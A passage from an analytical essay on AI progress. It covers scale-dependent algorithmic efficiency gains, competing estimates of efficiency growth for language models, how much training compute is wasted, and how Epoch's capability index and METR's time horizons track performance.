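| Changes that save the same factor at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The paper's abstract gives the total gain as 6,930-fold, about twice the figure from this calculation. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the calculated figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, missing inventions or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

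The total depends heavily on the exponents. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% moves the total to anywhere between 485-fold and 36,000-fold, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. In a review of an earlier version, Epoch AI objected that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP while the conclusions extended up to 10^23. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that the saving grows is much more secure than any particular number for the frontier. GPT-4 used about 1,500 times more compute than the calculation's 2023 figure, so even the frontier it considers is modest.

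*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that points the same way, done at the University of Chicago's XLab with a reduced, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three changes that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by about 3.5-fold. One of them, FlashAttention, mostly makes the same arithmetic run faster, so that figure may include time savings that would not appear in a count of operations. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, brought no training gain at this size. Josephson estimated from the literature that the Transformer cuts compute 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

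### Growth in compute as a source of efficiency

If a saving grows with compute, a developer can become more efficient without inventing anything. The original Transformer used about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. On the fitted curves, a Transformer needs about 120 times less compute than an LSTM at that scale, and about 1,400 times less at the 2023 compute figure. Using the same design in larger runs would therefore have raised measured efficiency more than tenfold.

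If the efficiency saving grows with training compute, the two trends that Hernandez and Brown multiplied are not independent. Their product can still be correct if the saving is measured at the right scale, but nobody can project compute and efficiency separately. For example, if the saving grows as C^0.33, where C is training compute, then effective compute grows as C^1.33, so each doubling of training compute brings 1.33 doublings of effective compute.

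When growth in compute slows, the Transformer's saving over an LSTM also grows more slowly. If compute rises fivefold a year, the saving rises 1.7-fold a year through scale alone, but if compute doubles every two years, it rises 12% a year. Earlier calculations of what would happen after a slowdown in compute assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 16 months, which may be too fast. If so, they understated the case for Garfinkel's forecast of slower progress. For ImageNet, however, nobody has worked out how much of the measured gain depended on scale.

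The measured rate also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters at a time. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always about twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to them is zero. Predicting how quickly the next generation will improve requires the comparison with ordinary Transformers, but historical trends mostly resemble the comparison with LSTMs.

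This complicates the case for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Estimates of the return to research attribute the entire measured efficiency gain to research, including any part that came from larger runs. Epoch AI concludes that this makes a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware look more likely than it is. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, treating scale dependence as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past algorithmic progress. It also says scale dependence could support or weaken the case for a software-driven acceleration, depending on the rest of the model.

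Scale dependence can also be seen more favourably. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that many new model designs were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small-scale comparisons capture almost none of that value, but without such designs the growth in compute since 2018 might have stalled.

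### Estimates for language models

Most estimates of efficiency for language models come from existing models' training compute, test results and release dates instead of new experiments. Some researchers choose a capability level and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Others fit an equation to all the data, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for images. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter, by an author who helped produce some of these estimates, found that their uncertainty ranges run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

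The most widely used estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining (initial training on text) fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. This figure is now mainly historical because the period it covers ends before reasoning models appeared. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold a year with their main method, and tenfold and 20-fold with two others. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated threefold that same year.

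These studies mix catch-up and frontier efficiency because they fit all kinds of models together. Their estimates can also be wrong if some developers have better methods than others at the same date. Parker Whitfill showed that accounting for this might lower the growth rate estimated in one of Ho's papers by as much as a factor of nine.

The highest central estimate is explicitly about catching up. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The author used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. For each capability level, the author drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year.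 An average weighted by the author's judgment of each level gives 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Catch-up efficiency on this scale is plausible, since later developers can copy methods, learn from a stronger model's outputs and avoid the first developer's mistakes. But trends fitted to a few models are very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that the same gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, over a year. Efficiency gains can also look too large if the first model used more compute than it needed.

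Controlled experiments give much lower rates. Patel and Han combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy tests, newer text cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Those two factors multiply to 44, but switching both design and text from the 2019 to the 2025 versions cut compute only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

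Their result may be too low for the frontier, because some designs help only in large models or with long texts. It may also be too high, because large models can tolerate mediocre text that would harm a small one. Patel and Han add that most newer collections are better selections from the same web pages, so this source of gains may run out unless AI-written text can replace it.

Steven Byrnes reaches a similarly low figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, although he says he has no experience of training language models. Leaving aside the Transformer and better choices of model size, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have cut the compute needed by less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that better methods cut it about fourfold a year, which would come to 16,000-fold over seven years.

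Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, its use drops to 40%, and its engineers improve the software until use is back at 60%. This is a 1.5-fold improvement, but the growth in compute already includes it. Amodei may also have been describing a recent speed-up rather than a seven-year average, though Byrnes thinks this explains only a small part of the difference.

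As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better use of the chips 2.5-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold and better data 8-fold. Only better algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's result.

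| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x (2x to 50x) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3x (2x to 40x) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x |
| Patel and Han | Catch-up with 2019 results, in small models | 1.57x |
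| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithm since 2018, by judgment | about 1.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Saving over LSTMs at growing scale, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x |

The Epoch AI review guesses that efficiency rises tenfold a year across all forms of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The review finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' designs, which aren't very different. It attributes much of the gain to better data and savings that depend on scale, but leaves open whether these account for a millionfold gain.

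The largest recent gains in frontier efficiency may have come from post-training. The same review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. These models also need more compute per answer. Public information about post-training compute is too limited to turn such gains into an annual rate.

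In the table, only the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is meant to isolate frontier efficiency, and it leaves out post-training. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, their estimate of 2.1-fold annual efficiency gains would make effective compute grow about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months. MIRI's forecast of 20-fold gains would instead give 100-fold growth and a doubling time of 1.8 months. But the second calculation applies the savings from reproducing existing results to training runs meant to surpass them.

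## How much compute was wasted, and what that changes

People who argue that returns are diminishing divide progress by all the compute that went into the largest models. If much of that compute did nothing for performance, the weak return may reflect waste, and developers could get more from later doublings of compute by wasting less.

In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask argues that forecasts of demand for AI chips don't separate waste from what AI fundamentally requires. In the title, he puts the distortion at about a millionfold. He points out that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained GPT-2 for $20 in 2024. Training it in 2019 cost about $43,000, by the estimate given earlier.

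### The useful share

Call the fraction of the counted compute that contributed to performance the useful share. Then

effective compute = useful share × training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If developers wasted 80% of their compute in both 2012 and 2018, useful compute grew 300,000-fold, the same as total compute. Wasting a constant share lowers the level of effective compute but doesn't change its growth rate. So waste can explain weak returns over a period only if the useful share fell during it. The table shows how much of the growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would be left after falls of different sizes in the useful share.

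| Fall in the useful share | Growth in useful compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000x | 18.2 |
| 3-fold | 100,000x | 16.6 |
| 8-fold | 37,500x | 15.2 |
| 550-fold | about 550x | 9.1 |
| 43,000-fold | 7x | 2.8 |

If waste explains half of the doublings in compute, the share of compute put to use must have fallen 550-fold. Even if AlexNet's training had wasted nothing, AlphaGo Zero's would have had to waste 99.8% of its compute. Garfinkel imagines an observer who overestimates the return on compute because they believe it grew only sevenfold. The last row shows the fall that would make their estimate correct.

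A millionfold waste would cancel about 20 doublings of compute, more than the whole rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. If all of that waste had appeared after 2012, AlphaGo Zero would have had less useful compute than AlexNet, which is hard to believe. Waste that already existed in 2012 doesn't affect the trend. Trask's figure is about demand for chips in general, so it may not apply to these two systems.

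If the useful share of compute has fallen, developers could also recover what was lost. Reversing a 550-fold fall would equal about four years of growth in training compute at the current rate of fivefold a year. Developers could make this gain only once, so even very large waste would be a reason for optimism about the next several years but little evidence about the years after.

### Idle hardware

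Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, for other chips or for someone to restart a failed job. The 300,000-fold figure already excludes this idle time. OpenAI mostly counted operations directly, and idle chips perform none. When it estimated compute from hardware instead, it assumed that GPUs ran at 33% of their rated speed and CPUs at 17%. Dividing those estimates by three to account for idle chips would correct for them twice.

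The trend could still be wrong if real utilisation had drifted from 33% over the years. Where OpenAI could use both methods, the results mostly agreed. For Seq2Seq, the early translation system, the two estimates were 0.085 and 0.093 petaflop/s-days.

Later estimates make similar corrections. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of AI development, assumes 40% utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. They assume less for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, because the model spends so much of that training generating answers. So a dollar may buy fewer operations as developers shift their budgets towards reinforcement learning, even if chip prices stay the same.

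Raising utilisation from 33% to 100% would triple the operations a set of chips performs. That is a one-time gain of 1.6 doublings, or about eight months of growth at the current rate. It would count as growth in training compute, so it would not raise the return per FLOP.

Entrants in a contest called DAWNBench competed to train an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy as cheaply as possible, and in under a year they cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60. The cost fell 184-fold, whereas Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold fall in operations for the same accuracy over four years. If the entrants also cut operations about tenfold, the remaining factor of 18 came from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware. Someone who measured AI progress in dollars could mistake much of this saving for better algorithms.

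Chips can also waste compute while they are busy. Developers commonly split training by giving each chip different examples, then adjusting the model once based on all of them. Doubling the number of examples per adjustment doesn't make the adjustment twice as good. OpenAI wrote that these diminishing returns limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016, but gave no figure for the loss. The compute count includes this waste, though not idle time, and the waste grows with the number of chips, so it could plausibly have lowered the useful share. But OpenAI also reported that new approaches, including very large batches of examples, had greatly raised the limit by 2017, at least for some applications.

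### Models of the wrong size

A developer can waste compute by training a model that is too large or too small for the available budget. Hernandez and Brown cite results from the EfficientNet paper in which systematic scaling of an image classifier's depth, width and image resolution cut compute fivefold or more compared with cruder ways of enlarging it. Their own tests suggested that AlexNet, ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 were all close to the right size for AlexNet's accuracy, so the 25-fold and 44-fold gains of the two newer networks probably owe little to badly sized models.

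Language models are the best example of the useful share of compute actually falling, though this happened after OpenAI's trend had ended. Until the Chinchilla study of 2022, many developers followed the older rule from Kaplan and colleagues and made their models too large for the amount of training text.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if a developer had followed the older rule exactly, the useful share of compute would have fallen from 83% at 10^20 FLOP to under 6% at 10^24. Compute doubles 13.3 times over that range, and waste would have cancelled 3.9 of those doublings, or nearly 30%. Anyone using such models to estimate returns would have underestimated them, and the pessimistic reading would have been partly wrong for the reason Trask gives.

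Developers could recover this loss by changing the rule, without new chips. Gundlach and colleagues count the recovery as an algorithmic gain, so their efficiency figure already includes it. Adding it again as waste removed would count it twice. This mistake is easier to make, and to see, with Go.

### Costly firsts and cheap repeats

OpenAI compared some kinds of AI research to the "tick-tock" pattern in chipmaking, in which a new capability (the tick) usually takes a great deal of compute and refined versions (the tock) then reach the same result with much less. In *May 2020 News*, Gwern (2020) commented on Hernandez and Brown's paper that the first prototype is never the best one, and that people need time and compute to work out how they should have built it. He saw the efficiency gain as a measure of "hardware overhang", meaning that the machines of the day could already do more than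 anyone knew how to get from them.

AlphaGo Zero is the obvious candidate for a wasteful first attempt, because the 300,000-fold trend ends there. About a year later AlphaZero matched it with an estimated eight times less compute. Hernandez and Brown derived the estimate in two steps. AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less compute, and it reached AlphaGo Zero's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

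4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

The 4.4 figure is a ratio of two rough estimates. If each were off by a factor of two, in opposite directions, the saving could be as low as 2-fold or as high as 32-fold.

Treating the whole factor of eight as waste cuts the growth in compute from 300,000-fold to 37,500-fold, or from 18.2 doublings to 15.2. Each remaining doubling is then worth about 20% more. Garfinkel's observer would have to lower their estimate of returns by a factor of 5.4 instead of 6.5, which is still a large correction.

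One can instead count the eightfold difference as an efficiency gain, but can't count it both ways. The table compares AlphaGo Zero with a new run that uses AlphaZero's methods and the same amount of compute. Effective compute is measured in units of AlexNet's training compute, and AlphaGo Zero's efficiency is set to 1 for simplicity.

| Treatment of the eightfold saving | AlphaGo Zero | New run, same compute | Gain |
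|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gained | 300,000 | 2.4 million | 8x |
| Waste removed | 37,500 | 300,000 | 8x |
| Both (wrong) | 37,500 | 2.4 million | 64x |

The first two rows differ in how much AlphaGo Zero's compute was worth but show the same improvement. The third counts one set of improvements twice, because it raises both the useful share and the efficiency eightfold.

In hindsight, AlexNet wasted compute too, not just AlphaGo Zero. Two years after AlexNet, GoogLeNet matched its performance with 4.3 times less compute. Dividing AlexNet's compute by 4.3 and AlphaGo Zero's by eight leaves growth of about 160,000-fold, or 17.3 doublings. This is less than one doubling below the raw figure, whereas correcting AlphaGo Zero alone removes three. By the methods known in 2018, AlexNet used 25 times more compute than necessary. Replacing 4.3 with 25 in the calculation gives growth in useful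 compute of about 940,000-fold, which is more than the raw figure.

The tick-tock account predicts this, since nearly every record-setting system is a tick. If the first system to reach a result always uses several times more compute than it needs, a trend drawn from one first to the next has roughly the same proportion of waste at both ends, so the waste cancels out.

The saving was smaller for OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which beat the world champions after ten months of training. Within two or three months (the paper and OpenAI's announcement differ), OpenAI had trained a new version, called Rerun, from scratch to the same skill with a fifth of the compute. But the publisher had changed the game's balance about every two weeks during the original run, so OpenAI Five kept having to adapt, while Rerun trained only on the final version. Some of the extra compute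 therefore went to adapting to these changes, though Hernandez and Brown couldn't say how much.

Waste is probably the wrong word for most of this. A useful definition covers only the compute that developers could have saved with the methods of their time, and AlphaGo Zero's developers could not have used AlphaZero's methods, which came about a year later. Under that definition, the eightfold saving is mostly an efficiency gain. If waste included everything that later knowledge could have saved, it would just be another name for algorithmic efficiency, and 96% of AlexNet's compute would count as wasted because ShuffleNet had not yet been invented. The eightfold saving isn't unusually large by recent standards, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

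### Models with more compute than their results needed

Some developers seem to get much less from their compute than others working at the same time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes DeepSeek-V3's tenfold compute saving over Meta's Llama 3 to three design changes. One was training the model to predict several pieces of text at once.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, raised such differences as an objection to MIRI's high estimate of catch-up efficiency. He thought the result was driven by Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which he described as widely believed to have used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the estimate's author reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold a year and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah accepted that he had been wrong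 about these models, but still thought the drop was significant for removing two data points. The rerun doesn't weaken his other suggestion, which was to report separately how fast developers catch up with efficient models and with inefficient ones.

How much the compute trend matters depends on whether the largest training runs still produce the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and didn't clearly beat its best rivals. Grok 4, the largest run of the period, used about 25 times as much as GPT-4.

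The largest training run after GPT-4 used 4.6 doublings more compute than GPT-4 did, but most of the leading models used at most 1.6 doublings more. Dividing those models' progress by 4.6 instead of 1.6 would understate their return per doubling by nearly a factor of three. This distortion is larger than any the Go case can produce, and it biases recent estimates towards pessimism. But the leading models also had better methods than GPT-4, so compute can't account for all of their extra performance.

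GPT-5 shows how hard it is to separate the two. Epoch thinks it was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor, in this case GPT-4.5. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Then the methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could now cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance for about a ninth of the total cost.

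OpenAI could presumably have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch suggests that it was losing customers to competitors and lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments, since a larger model needs more of all three. Much of GPT-4.5's compute therefore looks excessive only when compared with methods that matured around the time its training ended. The compute may also still have been useful, because developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch asks whether the larger model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's total, which would remove some of the apparent reduction in compute.

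Epoch did not expect many more savings of this kind. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, but only while it remained a small part of the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

### Experiments and failed runs

These trends count only the training run that produced the final model, so they leave out most of the compute that developers use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $1.8 billion went to running models for users and $5 billion to research and development. Only about $500 million of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest of the research and development money paid for experiments, basic research, the generation of training data, and models that OpenAI never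 released.

These figures come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for part of the year. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI spreads some research costs over time, and its estimate of the number of chips that trained GPT-4.5 ranges from 40,000 to 100,000. Even so, the conclusion that final runs take a small share looks safe. Denain and Wu found the same in the accounts that two Chinese AI companies published when they went public.

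| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares are of spending. Final runs make up a larger share of operations because they use chips more fully than experiments do. For example, if final runs reached 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18% of operations.

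OpenAI's 300,000-fold trend leaves out nearly all failed runs and dead ends, so they can't explain its weak returns. Adding them would make the returns look worse if compute for experiments has grown faster than compute for final runs. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher than that behind GPT-4.5. According to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

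OpenAI's trend includes the failed attempts for one system, Neural Architecture Search, which automated the design of image classifiers. It trained 12,800 small networks to find a good one, and OpenAI counted all of them, for a total of 22 petaflop/s-days. Each network took about a third of AlexNet's compute. If only the winning design counts as useful, the useful share was 1 in 12,800, but finding that design required training the others for comparison.

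Hernandez and Brown did the opposite with such searches, leaving out the compute used in EfficientNet's search when they calculated its 44-fold efficiency gain. They noted that other improvements make training succeed over a wider range of settings, so fewer runs fail and development takes less compute. They had no estimate of whether this saving was larger than the compute added by searches.

The same difficulty applies to experiments in general. Calling them waste while counting the efficiency gains they produce would treat those gains as free. As a rough calculation, suppose the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final runs in 2024 bought a threefold gain in efficiency, the usual estimate for a year of progress in pretraining. Final runs costing $500 million would then do what would have cost $1.5 billion with the old methods, saving $1 billion. If the next year's final runs cost 3.5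 times as much, in line with the trend in training costs, the same gain would save another $3.5 billion, and the experiments would have paid for themselves in two years. However, OpenAI may have taken some of the ideas from others, and the calculation leaves out cheaper inference and any ability that the old methods could not have reached.

People inside AI companies act as if extra experiments have some value. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that the company's Gemini programme would be about five times faster with ten times more compute. On that guess, which is only one person's impression, each doubling of compute makes research about 60% faster, a diminishing but still substantial return. AI 2027 likewise forecasts that the leading company will devote 35% of its compute to research experiments,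 more than to training runs.

Much of the value of an experiment may go to competitors. A company behind the frontier can learn which ideas work from publications and rumours, or train on a stronger model's answers, and skip the failed experiments. It should then be able to use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% if its video models are left out of the final runs, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind those models from the company's total compute.

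## What direct measurements of performance show

Excluding waste from the compute count gives a better measure of input, but estimating returns also requires a record of performance over time. A single test, or benchmark, rarely provides that record for long because, according to Epoch AI, models tend to reach near-perfect scores within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon cover longer periods. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the time horizon tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

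### How Epoch builds its index

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can get comparable values without ever having taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

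The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. On a given benchmark, each equal gain in points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If ten points raise the score from 27% to 50%, the next ten raise it to 73% and the ten after that to 88%.

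A single number can't fully describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their capability predicted and worse on one that uses images. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Nor does a high benchmark score show that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that top the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

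### The rise since 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 points a year before then, though it warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

| Model | Release | Index | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 26 |
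| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 27 |

The rates in the last column vary a lot because some of the gaps are only a few months long, and a model's score can easily be off by three points.

Ho and colleagues found the same break, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only as an initial warning.

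Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is stronger evidence. It fits eight kinds of curve to earlier data and compares how well each predicts later results. On three of four measures (the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data are consistent with either a single change of pace or a continuing acceleration.

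The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in them. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

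Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier kind. The newest models are above that trend. Extending the trend to 9 November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 came out, gives a score of about 168, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is one data point, and that Epoch had just changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched the score.

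An outside assessment of Anthropic also suggests a recent speed-up. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR estimated AI was making the company's research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times as fast. The assessment isn't fully independent of the index, because its benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of the index, according to a summary by Globaia.

### The length of tasks

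METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is easier to interpret than an index. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Its estimates are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

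The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends heavily on the fit's start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update with more long tasks, gave these doubling times.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

Later start dates leave fewer models to fit, so the estimate in the last row is the least certain. Other analyses find a smaller change. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier METR result in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four months in 2024, and Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

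In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Even if the whole reduction fell on the last model in a two-year fit, an 89-day doubling time would lengthen only to about 93 days.

The larger problem is that METR has too few tasks that the best models often fail. Researchers need such tasks to find the length at which an agent fails half the time, but few of METR's tasks take people longer than a day or two of work, so a handful of lucky successes can move the estimate by many hours. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached about 17 hours in April 2026. The horizon therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

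The index and the horizon agree fairly well over the range where both work. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains on the index correspond to exponential growth in task length. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

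Extending this relationship to Fable 5.2, which scores 24 points above GPT-5, gives a time horizon of about 100 hours. Nobody can check that figure with METR's current tasks.

### Points per doubling

One can estimate the return per doubling of effective compute from a record of performance. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If efficiency grows three- to sixfold a year, it adds another 1.6 to 2.6 doublings. Effective compute then doubles 3.9 to 4.9 times a year, so a gain of 15 points a year is 3.1 to 3.8 points per doubling. The table also gives results for two other estimates of efficiency and for the gain of 8 points a year before April 2024.

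| Efficiency growth per year | Effective doublings per year | Points per doubling, before April 2024 | Points per doubling, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 3x | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 6x | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10x | 5.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

In every row, the return per doubling nearly doubles after April 2024. This follows from assuming that inputs grew at the same rate before and after that date, which may well be wrong.

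The row for sixfold growth has a further problem, because Ho and colleagues derived that estimate from the same capability scores. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that the same company had trained in the same way. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models and got an average k of 0.168. On the scale that Epoch publishes, this is about 2.8 points per doubling.

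They then attributed the progress that compute could not explain, about 0.3 units (7 points) a year, to better methods. They expressed this as a saving in compute by using k to calculate how much extra compute would have produced the same gain. The calculation is circular, because dividing the total gain by the resulting effective compute gives k whatever the pace of progress was. The table shows 3.1 instead of 2.8 only because it uses slightly higher figures for the pace of progress and the growth in compute.

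The older estimate that efficiency triples each year avoids this circularity because it is based on how well models predict text, but it predates reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the index takes 15% more effective compute, or about 5 points per doubling. If efficiency tripled and the index rose 15 points each year, their estimate would imply that training compute grew only 2.7-fold a year.

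The value of k is more useful than the decomposition built on it, because k measures the return to compute with methods held fixed. But k is uncertain. The three Llama generations give values of 2.0, 3.0 and 3.3 points per doubling of compute, and the corresponding estimates of efficiency growth range from fourfold to 20-fold a year.

In Epoch's newer scores for Llama 3.1, the return seems to fall as the models get larger. The 70-billion-parameter model scores 10 points higher than the 8-billion one, and the 405-billion model scores only 3.5 points higher than the 70-billion one. If all three were trained on the same amount of text, the gain per doubling of training compute is 3.2 points for the first step and 1.4 for the second. However, the 90% intervals for the two larger models overlap, and none of the three is a reasoning model.

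### Why the pace might have risen

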